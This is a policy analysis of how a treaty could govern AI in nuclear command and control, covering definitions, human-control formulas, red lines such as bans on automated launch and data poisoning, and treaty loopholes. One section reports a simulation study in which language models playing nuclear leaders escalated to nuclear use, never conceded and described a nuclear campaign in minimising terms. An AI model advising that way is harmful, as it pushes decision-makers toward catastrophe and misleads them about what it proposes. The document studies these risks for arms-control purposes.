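A definition by function would cover Oko, a neural network and a language model alike, provided the treaty lists that function. But it would also cover programs that have run for decades without much trouble, such as the satellite software that distinguishes missile plumes from background clutter. Lists also leave gaps. A program that only summarises intelligence reports doesn't detect, predict or rank anything, so drafters would have to add summarising to the list, and keep adding functions as new products appear.

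The definition by effect comes closest to the danger, but it covers much more than AI. The training tape that caused the 1979 false alarm would arguably qualify. Switzerland abstained on one preambular paragraph of the General Assembly's resolution for a related reason. It sees malfunction, exploitation and intrusion as risks of digital systems in general (UN Transcripts). Effects are also hard to judge before something goes wrong. Each state would assess its own software, and a state with something to hide would declare its software harmless.

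The most important rule, that humans control the decision to launch, doesn't depend on how a treaty defines AI. If a machine decides to launch, people have lost control whether it runs a neural network or a few hundred lines of 1980s code. A treaty could therefore apply its human control rule to all software in the systems it covers. It could then define AI by technique for the extra duties that only make sense for trained models, such as testing a model on data it hasn't seen. If that definition missed a system, the gap would matter less because the human control rule would still apply.

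### Which systems the treaty covers

The narrowest workable scope for the treaty is launch execution, defined as "the equipment and procedures that authenticate, transmit and carry out an order to use nuclear weapons". States could easily accept this scope, since no nuclear-armed state has publicly proposed automating launch execution. However, it leaves out warning, planning and advice, where developers are putting AI.

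A treaty could instead cover all of NC3, but governments define the term differently. In China, it refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), while the American definition covers the infrastructure for all five functions of nuclear command. If the two countries signed a treaty on "NC3" and each applied its own definition, the United States would take on the wider obligation. It is also unclear whether the term includes early warning. According to the Associated Press, the ban treaty's parties listed early-warning systems alongside command, control and communication in their December 2026 declaration, which suggests that not everyone takes their inclusion for granted.

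Listing the functions would avoid the problem: "all systems that a party uses to detect and assess a nuclear attack, to plan nuclear operations, to advise the person who can order nuclear use, and to transmit and carry out that order". But the boundary would still move as the US connects NC3 to its other military networks. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for joint command aims to connect sensors and forces across the services and to use AI to help commanders "make sense" of incoming data. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3 into this network, and that a later version extends the network to key allies. As the two merge, a treaty on NC3 would cover much of the American military's information system. In October 2024 the head of US Strategic Command spoke of AI's potential for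 "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". In March 2026 the current commander called AI and machine learning "integral" to the command's mission, in a statement that the Arms Control Association's director quoted in July.

The broadest scope would add systems outside NC3, where it is easy to confuse those that supply NC3 with information and those that threaten it. An intelligence agency's image-recognition software, for example, may supply it. Drafters could cover such systems based on how their output is used, regardless of who owns the computer, by including "any AI output that personnel use in a warning assessment, a nuclear plan, or advice to the person who can order nuclear use". The agency could then run its software as it liked until someone passed a result into the nuclear chain, when the treaty's duties would begin. This is probably the most useful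 clause on scope, because it also covers the analyst who pastes reports into a chatbot. However, it depends on people keeping track of where information came from, which they don't always do.

No definition of NC3 can include the systems that threaten it, so a treaty that addresses attacks on NC3 needs a separate rule on the attacks themselves. Ukrainian forces used AI-guided drones on a large scale in 2024 and 2025, and Su and colleagues record damage to Russian early-warning radars, warning aircraft and strategic bombers. A treaty among nuclear-armed states wouldn't bind Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, and no state at war would accept a limit on conventional strikes against targets that also have a nuclear role.

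### In the loop, on the loop and meaningful control

A person is "in the loop" if a system cannot act until that person approves. The Pentagon's 2012 definition, written for weapons in general, requires a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. A person "on the loop" supervises a system that acts by itself and can step in to stop it. Meaningful human control is control by someone who has the information, time and authority to refuse what a system proposes. The three arrangements make quite different demands on the people involved:

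| Arrangement | Information | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | What the system proposes | No minimum; the system waits, though the missiles don't | To approve or withhold approval |
| On the loop | That the system is about to act | Enough to step in before the act takes effect | To stop the system |
| Meaningful human control | The proposal, the evidence for it and the system's known weaknesses | Enough to check the evidence and consider alternatives | To refuse, delay or choose something else |

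On-the-loop supervision is fine for software that reroutes messages around a jammed link, because an operator can reverse a bad choice. It is useless for launch, since nobody can recall a missile. In-the-loop control is necessary for launch, but a system can easily meet that requirement formally without giving a person real control. A president with ninety seconds to approve one recommended strike is in the loop, but can't check whether the reported attack is real.

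Most of the detailed work on meaningful control comes from talks on conventional autonomous weapons. A 2024 UN report on states' views, which Su and colleagues summarise, lists abilities that people should keep: to exercise judgement, to limit a system's tasks and targets, to change its objectives, and to interrupt it or turn it off. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on army command, uses a framework by the legal scholars Boutin and Woodcock, who add that people should understand how the system works and be able to monitor its reliability.

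The International Committee of the Red Cross wants people to keep significant control over a weapon's critical functions, meaning the selection and attack of targets. In a conventional strike, these usually happen close together. In the American nuclear system, however, Strategic Command and the regional commands nominate, vet and select targets long before any crisis, and the president later chooses among the resulting options. If software had picked the targets, the president could still make the final decision without anyone having exercised judgement about what the missiles would hit. Meaningful control over nuclear use therefore requires people with real authority at several stages, including routine target planning.

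Time is the hardest condition to write into a treaty, because the flight time of the attacker's missiles limits how long leaders have to decide. In their 2022 paper, France, Britain and the United States promised procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis", without naming a figure. Drafters can't guarantee leaders ten minutes, but they can define control so that silence never counts as approval, which would at least rule out software that acts when a timer expires.

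States disagree about the phrase "meaningful human control". Pakistan supports it for nuclear decisions, but Russia opposes its use in international agreements, along with "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" and several similar terms, because it says international law does not clearly define them. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than "control". Iran, voting for the 2025 resolution, praised it for underscoring the need for "meaningful human control", although the word "meaningful" is not in the text.

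Drafters could drop the adjective and write out the conditions: "A person controls a decision if that person can examine the evidence for it, including evidence that no AI system has processed; can refuse or delay it; and if no system acts when the person does not answer." Russia could then no longer say that the term was undefined, but it might still object because it also dislikes discussion of the "forms and degree of human involvement".

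Another question is which human must have control. Britain promised "human political control" of its nuclear weapons in its 2022 defence AI strategy, and in India only the political council of the Nuclear Command Authority can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Most other pledges refer only to humans, which could mean a lieutenant or a prime minister.

### Four formulas compared

Governments have already produced four short formulas that a treaty could borrow:

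- The United States and China (2024): "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".
- France and the United Kingdom, with the United States (2022): human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use.
- The General Assembly's resolution 80/23 (2025): "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons.
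- US law (the defence act for fiscal 2025): AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

The American–Chinese formula covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not cover software that shapes what a leader believes beforehand, unless "control" implies that the leader understands the situation. "Use" also leaves out decisions to raise the alert level or to stop an attack already under way. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear review was worded more carefully, and referred to decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear employment.

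The French and British formula also covers actions before and after that moment, through the words "informing" and "executing". Its scope depends largely on the word "critical", for which the governments gave no test. One of them could say that a radar filter isn't critical because satellites also watch for missiles. The formula requires both human control and "involvement", but the second adds little, since a person can be involved in an action without controlling it. The three governments repeated the formula in October 2025, in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), while opposing the UN resolution. In its national report of May 2026, the Trump administration used a shorter version, promising a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions. This version omits "all actions critical to", so the promise could be wider, because it isn't limited to critical actions,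 or much narrower, because a single person anywhere in the informing process might satisfy it.

The Assembly demanded human control over NC3 systems, "including" those with AI, so the demand also covers older automation. But oversight of a system can be quite shallow. For example, a commander may oversee a radar network by reading monthly test results without ever examining a particular warning. The resolution's next paragraph adds that NC3 systems with AI should not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. This wording still allows software to carry out a decision automatically once a person has made it.

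Congress's formula protects the physical steps that staff and launch crews take to carry out the president's order, but not the president's decision itself. It is the only one of the four formulas worded to apply to AI alone, so only it needs a definition of AI. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, from Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, interprets it as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications.

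The United States has endorsed all of these formulas except the Assembly's, so an American official who wanted to defend a new system could choose whichever one fit it best.

### Perimeter and other hard cases

Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s that Western writers often call the Dead Hand, is a better test of the formulas than any imagined system. Its purpose was to ensure retaliation after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Russia publishes almost nothing about it, so outsiders rely on former officers and journalists. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), the leadership could switch the system on during a crisis. It then checked whether sensors had registered nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and whether links to the high command had failed. If so, a few duty officers in a deep bunker gained the authority to fire command rockets, which would fly across the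 country transmitting launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered and rejected a version without the officers, though some other accounts describe a system that could work without them. General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty.

A serious argument for Perimeter is that leaders have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning if they are sure that retaliation will follow even if they die. According to public descriptions, the system uses sensors and fixed logic, so a treaty that defined AI by technique would leave out the most automated launch system known to exist.

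In the table below, a formula covers a case if it requires something of a person at the point where the software operates. A state can still comply with the formula in such a case.

| Case | US–China: "the decision to use" | France–UK: "informing and executing" | Resolution 80/23: NC3 systems | US law: "positive human actions" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based missile detector | No: it works before the decision | Yes, if the warning is "critical" | Yes: systems without AI count | No: not AI by technique, and not execution |
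| Trained classifier with analysts downstream | No: it works before the decision | Yes, if the warning is "critical" | Yes: part of early warning | No: it informs but does not execute |
| Language model that drafts the leader's briefing | Doubtful: only if control requires understanding | Yes: the clearest case of informing | Only if the drafting tool counts as NC3 | No: it informs but does not execute |
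| Perimeter, as publicly described | Yes: it concerns the launch decision itself | Yes: sensors inform and rockets execute | Yes: plainly NC3 | No: limited to AI and to the US president |
| AI that tracks mobile launchers for conventional forces | No | No, unless the tracks also inform a nuclear decision | No: outside NC3 | No |
| Commercial model used by planning staff | No: months before any decision | Doubtful: is planning "critical"? | Doubtful: planning is an NC3 function, but an office tool may not be an NC3 system | No: it does not execute an order |

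Having analysts review the classifier's alarms may satisfy the French and British formula less fully than it seems. The analysts can reject false alarms, but they never see the tracks the classifier has discarded, so they cannot catch launches it missed unless someone also samples the discarded data.

The briefing has a similar weakness. To keep the summary short, the model might leave out a note in the underlying reports that only the satellites, and not the radars, have detected an attack. The leader would then keep every formal power of decision but lack the one fact that would have prompted a delay. Only the French and British formula clearly applies here, and it doesn't specify what the person involved must check.

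Perimeter probably complies with the American–Chinese formula when officers are in the bunker, because people switch it on and fire the rockets. If the officers were removed, a government could still argue that the leader had decided to use nuclear weapons by switching the system on, and had attached conditions to that decision. On that reading, the formula permits a doomsday machine as long as somebody armed it deliberately. A treaty could remove the ambiguity by requiring a person to decide on the launch after the events that prompt it. Britain's phrase "human political control" would be stricter still, since duty officers are not political leaders, but it would also forbid many ordinary arrangements for delegating authority if a capital is destroyed.

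None of the formulas clearly covers AI that tracks mobile launchers for conventional forces, even though such tracking could pressure the state that owns the launchers to use them early. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan point out that AI could also improve the guidance of conventional missiles that might attack the launchers. The danger comes from that state's fears, which no amount of human control on the tracking side would ease.

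A treaty that covered only AI running on NC3 computers would not cover a planner who asks a commercial model to compare target lists and then types the answer into a plan. A clause that covered AI output used in nuclear plans would apply.

### Too broad to accept, too narrow to matter

A sceptic could argue from these cases that no definition would be both acceptable to nuclear-armed states and useful. If the definitions cover the briefing and the planning staff, they will also apply to a large part of a state's military software, and nuclear-armed states will refuse them. India has already objected to stigmatising a whole technology. A treaty with definitions narrow enough for these states to accept would forbid only what nobody plans to do. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that preventing AI from taking independent control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce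 the risk of an unintended launch.

Four of the nine nuclear-armed states have already accepted the broadest wording on upstream software. France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States endorsed the 2024 Blueprint for Action, a non-binding text from a summit on military AI, which repeats the call for human control over actions "critical" to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. This committed them to little, because each state decides for itself what is "critical". A treaty would have to replace that word with a list, and governments would start to resist over what the list included.

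Their resistance would also depend on what obligations follow from the definition. A broad definition is alarming if it imposes a ban or inspections, but much less so if it requires states to keep a person responsible for each output and to record where the output came from. Drafters could use the narrow scope for prohibitions and the broad one for lighter duties. This would considerably ease the dilemma, although a state that wants to conceal how far it has integrated AI would dislike even a light duty.

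Saltini and Pan would avoid most of the definitions. They borrow from American reactor safety, where regulators increasingly set a required result and leave the method open. The regulator illustrates this with a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, by whatever device. For NC3, they suggest a limit such as less than a 1 in 10 million chance of accidental launch per year, whatever mix of people and software a state uses. Analysts would estimate the risk with event trees, which multiply the chances that each safeguard fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software reports a non-existent attack once in ten years, and that the backup systems, the duty officers and the leader each miss the error one time in a hundred. The risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10 million a year, exactly at the limit. If a convincing display makes the officers miss the error half the time,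 the risk rises to 1 in 200,000.

The calculation is a good way to find weak points in a design, and it applies equally to Oko and a neural network. It is much less convincing as a treaty obligation. Nobody can measure how often a president would believe a false attack warning, and the multiplication is only valid if the safeguards fail independently, which they won't if the officers and the backup rely on the same model. Saltini and Pan accept that these methods are weak on human and organisational factors, and that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They reply that this inability would itself show how little a promise of human control guarantees. That is fair, but two governments that distrust each other could produce any number they liked.

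The narrow definition is also more valuable than the sceptic allows. In December 2024 Karakaev said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because the military had not yet fully studied even the AI it was introducing for some routine operations. His judgement was about the state of the technology, which has improved a great deal since. A rule that requires militaries to give up nothing today may be hard to obtain once a general staff has a system it trusts.

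## The red lines a treaty would draw

A red line is a use of AI, or an act against another state's systems, that a treaty would forbid outright. Governments mention a ban on automated launch most often. Campaigners and researchers have proposed several others, most of which would restrict things militaries may actually want to do.

The longest list of red lines is in the Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), written with the Strategic Foresight Group. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), better known as the Rome Declaration, calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. It doesn't define "reckless", so a government could sign such a treaty and describe all its projects as careful. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, quotes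 a researcher who says the declaration's practical value will depend on whether governments turn its principles into rules.

The table groups the proposals by whether they would restrict how states use AI, what systems they build, or how they interfere with others' systems.

| Restricts | Red line | Proposed wording | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | No automated launch decision | An automated system should never make "the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon" | Global Nobel Laureates Assembly |
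| Use | No warning that rests on AI alone | "another source of input for comparative assessment" wherever probabilistic AI detects threats or supports decisions | Future of Life Institute |
| Use | No pre-emptive strike triggered by prediction | Avoid AI that might "autonomously initiate pre-emptive strikes based on predictive algorithms" | Future of Life Institute |
| Use | No AI targeting | No AI-assisted software "for the selection of nuclear war plan targets", or for new targeting during a nuclear conflict | Arms Control Association |
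| System | Separate launch command | "airgap the launch command from the decision support and early warning systems" | Future of Life Institute |
| System | Moratorium on high-risk models | No advanced deep learning models in the riskiest parts of NC3 until they are "entirely interpretable" | Saltini |
| System | Firebreaks | Automatic blocks on "nuclear weapons employment or escalation without human approval" | Arms Control Association |
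| Interference | No cyberattack | "No cyberattacks on NC3 systems and critical crisis communication channels" | Future of Life Institute |
| Interference | No data poisoning | "no deliberate creation and distribution of poisoned datasets" | Future of Life Institute |

### Bans on uses of AI

The ban on automated launch decisions would stop a machine from making the final decision to launch. Its main loophole is that it doesn't cover the steps before that decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin imagines software turning satellite and radar data into a confident recommendation for the leader, with no people involved along the way. The leader still makes the final decision, but has only the information the software supplied.

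The rule about warnings would deal with part of that problem. A state that used probabilistic AI to detect threats would have to check the AI's answer against a second source. The rule has a loophole, because another model reading the same satellite feed would technically count as a second source. The Future of Life Institute also suggests, as a voluntary safeguard, duplicate algorithms trained on different data. That is better, but both algorithms could still be wrong if an enemy made the satellite collect misleading data.

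The false alarm of November 1979 shows what a useful second source looks like. Lin argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the training tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape supplies all the data a real attack would produce. That is true of software that receives only the warning computer's output, but in 1979 the direct sensor data contradicted the tape. The rule should therefore require a different kind of sensor, whose data reach a person without passing through the model. The United States already comes close to this by requiring two kinds of sensor. A state with radars but no warning satellites would find it much harder to comply.

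Drafters would also have to decide what happens when the sources disagree. No nuclear-armed state would accept a ban on retaliating until both confirmed an attack, because an enemy could make retaliation unlawful by destroying the radars first. A more realistic rule would require officers to report the disagreement to the leader.

The ban on predictive strikes addresses a use of AI that some strategists find attractive. Saltini describes "predictive forecasting", in which software analyses troop movements, supply lines and other intelligence to identify a threat before it emerges. The proposed wording forbids only systems that might start a strike "autonomously". A president could still strike first because the same software forecast a 90% chance of a nuclear attack within six hours, and this would break no rule. The forecast would deserve very little trust, since there has never been a nuclear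 missile attack to test such forecasts against.

A stricter rule could forbid leaders from ordering a first strike because of an AI forecast. But leaders rarely act for a single reason, and a government could always say that other intelligence had persuaded them. An easier rule to follow would bar anyone from giving a leader an AI estimate of the chance of attack without the evidence behind it.

The Arms Control Association would also keep AI out of target selection, both in prepared war plans and in "adaptive targeting", where planners devise new strikes during a conflict. Militaries would give up more under this ban than under most of the other bans on use. The ban would also raise the problem of older software, because both superpowers automated parts of missile targeting during the Cold War. The main loophole is the word "selection". If software ranked ten thousand sites and an officer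 approved the top two hundred, the officer would formally have selected them.

### Bans on types of system

An air gap is a physical separation between computer systems, with no electronic connection. If a treaty required an air gap between launch command and the systems used for warning and decision support, a false alarm or a hacked model could not trigger a launch order by itself. Engineers can also apply this rule without settling what counts as AI.

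People would still carry information across the gap, as they should. An officer who believed a false warning could pass it to the president by telephone, so the air gap would not protect against automation bias. Malicious software can also cross, as the Stuxnet worm did when it reached an isolated uranium enrichment plant in Iran, probably on a USB drive. The main loophole in the wording is that it separates warning and decision support from launch command but does not cover AI on the launch side, such as software that reroutes orders around a jammed link. The United States would have a further difficulty, because it is connecting NC3 more closely to its other military networks.

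Saltini proposed the moratorium for the P5 in 2023. It would cover the most advanced deep learning models, especially large language models, in the areas of NC3 where an error would matter most. To identify these cases, she suggests scoring the model and its intended use separately. The model's score would reflect how far people can understand its reasoning, how many kinds of task it can do, how well it performs, how it improves with more data and computing power, and how reliable it is. Reliability would include whether the model makes confident errors, whether it is vulnerable to cyberattack, and whether it follows its operators' intentions.

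For the use, she proposes three levels of autonomy and four levels of impact:

- Low: monitoring the health of systems, finding communication routes, training.
- Moderate: analysing sensor data, cyber defence, logistics.
- High: suggesting courses of action in a crisis, identifying targets or preparations for a launch.
- Very high: autonomous retaliation.

Saltini presents this as a first framework and gives no weights or cut-off, so a state can't yet tell which of its systems the moratorium would cover. The scale could also mislead, because it rates sensor analysis as moderate-impact even though a false attack warning could start there. Impact alone would not determine a system's risk, however, since Saltini says that an opaque, error-prone vision model would be high-risk in satellite image analysis. Her scheme also seems to treat better performance as a source of risk, because more capable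 models bring new hazards. If so, a state could lower its score by installing a worse model.

The moratorium's main loophole is that it would end once models were "entirely interpretable" and their technical risks solved. A strict reading of this condition could make the ban permanent, while a loose one would let each government announce that its own model had passed. A fixed term of perhaps five years, which the parties could renew together, would be less ambitious but much harder to misread.

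Su and colleagues suggest a way to avoid scoring AI models by risk. All nuclear-armed states would first commit to human control over nuclear decisions, then identify the systems where advanced AI worried them most and agree on technical red lines for those. A list of named systems would be clearer than a risk score, and it would not go out of date whenever developers invented a new kind of model. But states would have to discuss systems they prefer to keep secret.

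Firebreaks are closer to a design requirement than a prohibition. The Arms Control Association wants automated "tripwires" or "firebreaks" that block escalation until a person approves it. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026), by the association's director, later proposed technical talks on them. Neither proposal explains how a firebreak would work. In a simple version, software that plans conventional strikes could hold a list of an enemy's missile silos, warning radars and command bunkers, and block any strike order against them until a senior officer approved it.

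Such a firebreak could prevent a danger that most of the other red lines don't cover. Lin gives the example of an AI authorized to carry out non-nuclear attacks on satellites. If those satellites also supported nuclear forces, their owner could see the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike, even though the AI had no connection to the attacker's NC3. A firebreak would at least make a person consider that risk before the attack.

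The main loophole is the term "escalation", because whether an act escalates a war depends on how the enemy understands it, and software can't reliably predict that. A list of forbidden targets is more practical, but it would miss a mobile launcher that nobody had identified. Operators could also get used to approving requests, and may stop thinking about each one if they see two hundred in a day rather than two in a war.

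### Interference with other states' systems

A state that corrupts a rival's warning software endangers itself, because the rival might then detect missiles that don't exist and retaliate. This gives both sides a reason to accept a ban on such tampering. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a precedent. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed not to interfere with the satellites and other technical means the other used to check compliance.

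The Future of Life Institute has the most detailed wording, but its opening sentence should be revised. Parties would undertake not to use "AI applications in NC3 systems" with the intent to harm or gain unauthorised access to another party's nuclear capabilities. Read literally, this might not cover attackers' tools, which normally run from their own intelligence or cyber agencies, outside NC3. The separate line against cyberattacks is better because it protects the target whatever tool the attacker uses, with or without AI.

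Espionage is the main loophole in the cyberattack ban. An intruder who copies files from a command network needs much the same access as one who plans to alter them, so the victim may not be able to tell which is happening. A ban on all intrusion would remove the ambiguity, but nuclear-armed states rely on spying and would be very unlikely to give it up. Some may also want to keep the option of disabling an enemy's command system at the start of a war. Because a real ban on cyberattacks would remove that option, it would be both more valuable and harder to negotiate than the ban on automated launch.

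The treaty would have another gap if a violation required intent. As militaries connect nuclear and conventional networks, an attack on an ordinary communications satellite could also cut off nuclear forces, and the attacker could truthfully say it had not meant to.

The data poisoning rule would need to distinguish corrupting a rival's data from ordinary military deception, such as camouflage and dummy weapons. If a state parks inflatable missile launchers in a forest, its rival may train a model on satellite photographs of them. Calling the decoys a breach would be strange, especially for countries whose deterrent depends on hiding mobile missiles. Drafters could forbid parties to alter data or models inside another party's systems, or data and models on their way there, while allowing physical deception. This would still miss false material that a state put on the open internet in the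 hope that a rival would train on it.

Su and colleagues suggest a norm against poisoning "safety-critical data streams", and cooperation to detect it. They also see protection against terrorists and other non-state actors as a possible place to start. All nuclear-armed states share that interest, and they could begin without accusing one another.

### An illustrative clause, and three ways around it

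The clause below is only an illustration. No government or organisation has proposed it.

> *Illustration, first draft:* No party shall permit an AI system to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

A state with a system like Perimeter could evade this draft by saying that the system contained no AI. Replacing "an AI system" with "software or any other automatic device" would close this loophole.

A state could also claim that its leader had already made the launch decision by switching the system on. To prevent this, the clause should require a person to order the launch after the events that prompt it.

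A third evasion would begin with a genuine human order. After an attack, a president might approve one strike and tell commanders to "continue as necessary", leaving software to choose the later targets and times. The order should therefore name its targets and set a time when it expires.

A revised illustrative clause could read: "No party shall launch a nuclear weapon except on the order of a person, given after any events that prompt the launch. The order shall name the targets and state when it expires. No software or other automatic device shall give, alter or extend an order, or treat a failure to answer as consent. Software may transmit and carry out an order that a person has given."

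Without the last sentence, the clause might forbid encrypted messages and missile guidance.

The repaired clause could create difficulties for Britain, where each prime minister writes letters for the commanders of the nuclear-armed submarines to open if an attack has destroyed the government. Because the letters predate the attack, they couldn't count as the order, so a commander would have to give it. That keeps a person in charge, but it fits awkwardly with Britain's promise of "human political control".

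The clause also does not prevent an officer from approving whatever the software recommends. Drafters could add the conditions for meaningful human control, but each one would give governments another reason to object.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Several of the red lines would limit the advice software gives leaders, so it matters how AI systems behave in a nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

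On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at once. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, described in words without numbers to indicate their severity. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more escalatory one, and only the affected side knew about it.

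| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95% of games both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts and threats, which is different from using nuclear weapons. All-out war was rare. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated choices that were already extreme. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, in one game.

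No model ever chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

Deadlines seem to have strongly affected GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne can't fully isolate the effect of the deadline, because the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. The result is still troubling for software that might advise a leader with a few minutes to decide. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign on the last turn and described it as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". A leader who read only that description could easily underestimate what the model was proposing.

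These results are weak evidence about what would happen in a real command centre. The models played leaders, and might behave differently as advisers. They were also playing a game that one side would win, with no lives at stake. No people played the same game for comparison, although Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Each model's percentages also appear to rest on only 14 plays, counting both sides of its game against itself, so one different outcome would change a figure by about seven points.

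Real staffs can also reject advice. In crisis exercises that Saltini helped to run with experts from the five recognised nuclear powers, many participants preferred traditional systems to AI for both warning and data analysis. Participants were more inclined to trust the AI when it agreed with what they already believed, and younger ones tended to trust it more. If real leaders behave similarly, a cautious president might ignore a model's aggressive advice, while one who already wanted to strike might welcome it. Shanahan warns, however, that no current model or simulation can capture the whole of NC3 in a real crisis.

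The evidence is strong enough to justify restricting AI-generated options in a crisis until someone has tested them with trained staff. Kimball worries that commanders will receive lists of options that leave out creative solutions, and the absence of concessions in Payne's games makes this more plausible. A treaty could require people to write the list of responses and always include waiting. Software could still estimate the consequences of each response.

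### AI that strengthens human control

One objection to red lines is that they could block AI that would make nuclear weapons safer. Lin argues that AI could enhance human control in some settings, since every nuclear-armed state wants to control access to its weapons. For example, software might detect that the person entering a code was not behaving like the code's usual owner. Faster analysis could also leave leaders more time, although the Future of Life Institute points out that neither side gains an advantage if both optimise for speed.

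This is a good argument against a general ban on AI in NC3, but most of the proposed red lines would allow these uses. The moratorium is the most likely exception, because a broad version could exclude a model that catches false alarms. The treaty could distinguish between software that can only stop a launch and software that can start one. Even software that can only stop a launch is a risk, because an enemy who triggered it could disable the other side's weapons. A state would therefore want people to be able to override the block, and it would have to protect that override too.

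### A ban on something no state admits wanting

Another objection is that the ban on automated launch would forbid only something that no government admits it wants. The Arms Control Association records that even Russia, which had been less explicit than the other recognised nuclear powers, told the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in May 2026 that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces.

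But the idea has supporters. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) notes that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have publicly argued that the United States needs its own "dead hand" to deter an attack that might destroy its leadership. Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried about a state that uses automation to support aggression. Suppose Russia invaded Estonia and threatened nuclear war if NATO intervened. NATO might not believe the threat, because carrying it out would invite a devastating reply. But if a computer would launch automatically, Russia's leader would have less opportunity to back down, and NATO might take the threat more seriously. The usual comparison is to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

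In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

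In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, people who read the automated version put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read the ordinary version, and the chance of an accidental launch over 13 points higher. Among those who read the automated version, 20% strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary version. The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, dropped a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. Participants again found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

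In the third experiment, 117 members of Parliament each read both versions. Their support for defying Putin was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. Yet they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both cases, so greater credibility can't easily explain why they were more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain about their estimates for a machine, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

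The experiments show that automation could be tempting, but not that it would work in a real crisis. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would have to convince its enemies that it was, and many leaders would hate to give up the decision. Schwartz and Horowitz say their findings do not mean states should adopt such systems. According to a Royal Australian Air Force summary, the measures they recommend include bans on nuclear automation.

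If automated threats work, the case for a ban becomes stronger, because a state that used them would gain its advantage by making a catastrophe more likely for everyone, and its rivals would have a reason to copy it. If two rivals both had automated systems, neither could back down, as in a game of chicken where both drivers have thrown away the steering wheel.

A treaty probably wouldn't stop a leader who was already prepared to invade a NATO country, but it would give that leader more to lose by threatening to use an automated system. Such a system can frighten an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so a state that used one for coercion would have to announce that it had broken the treaty. A system built only to guarantee retaliation could stay hidden, as Perimeter did until after the Soviet Union collapsed.

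## What states would report, and how often

Red lines would leave much of the AI in NC3 legal, including most warning filters and planning software. Other states would still want to know roughly what this software does and where people check it. A treaty could require periodic reporting, in which each party discloses specified information to the others at fixed intervals. Existing arrangements for missiles, biology and conventional forces show what such reports can achieve and how they go wrong.

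### Reports, declarations and notifications

Periodic reports let other states see what has changed since a state's first declaration. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each party declares its relevant chemicals and facilities when it joins, then reports on its activities every year. By the end of 2024 only Tonga still owed its initial declaration, according to the OPCW (2025), the organisation that implements the convention. The yearly declarations require more follow-up. The OPCW had received 76 by the deadline in March 2024, and its staff raised punctuality in several meetings with governments.

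Notifications are tied to events rather than a schedule, like the launch announcements under the Hague Code on missiles. Verification goes further than a report or notification because it means collecting and judging evidence on whether a state keeps its obligations. A report is only the state's own account, but it can help with verification later by giving inspectors and intelligence agencies a specific claim to check.

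### What governments and experts have proposed

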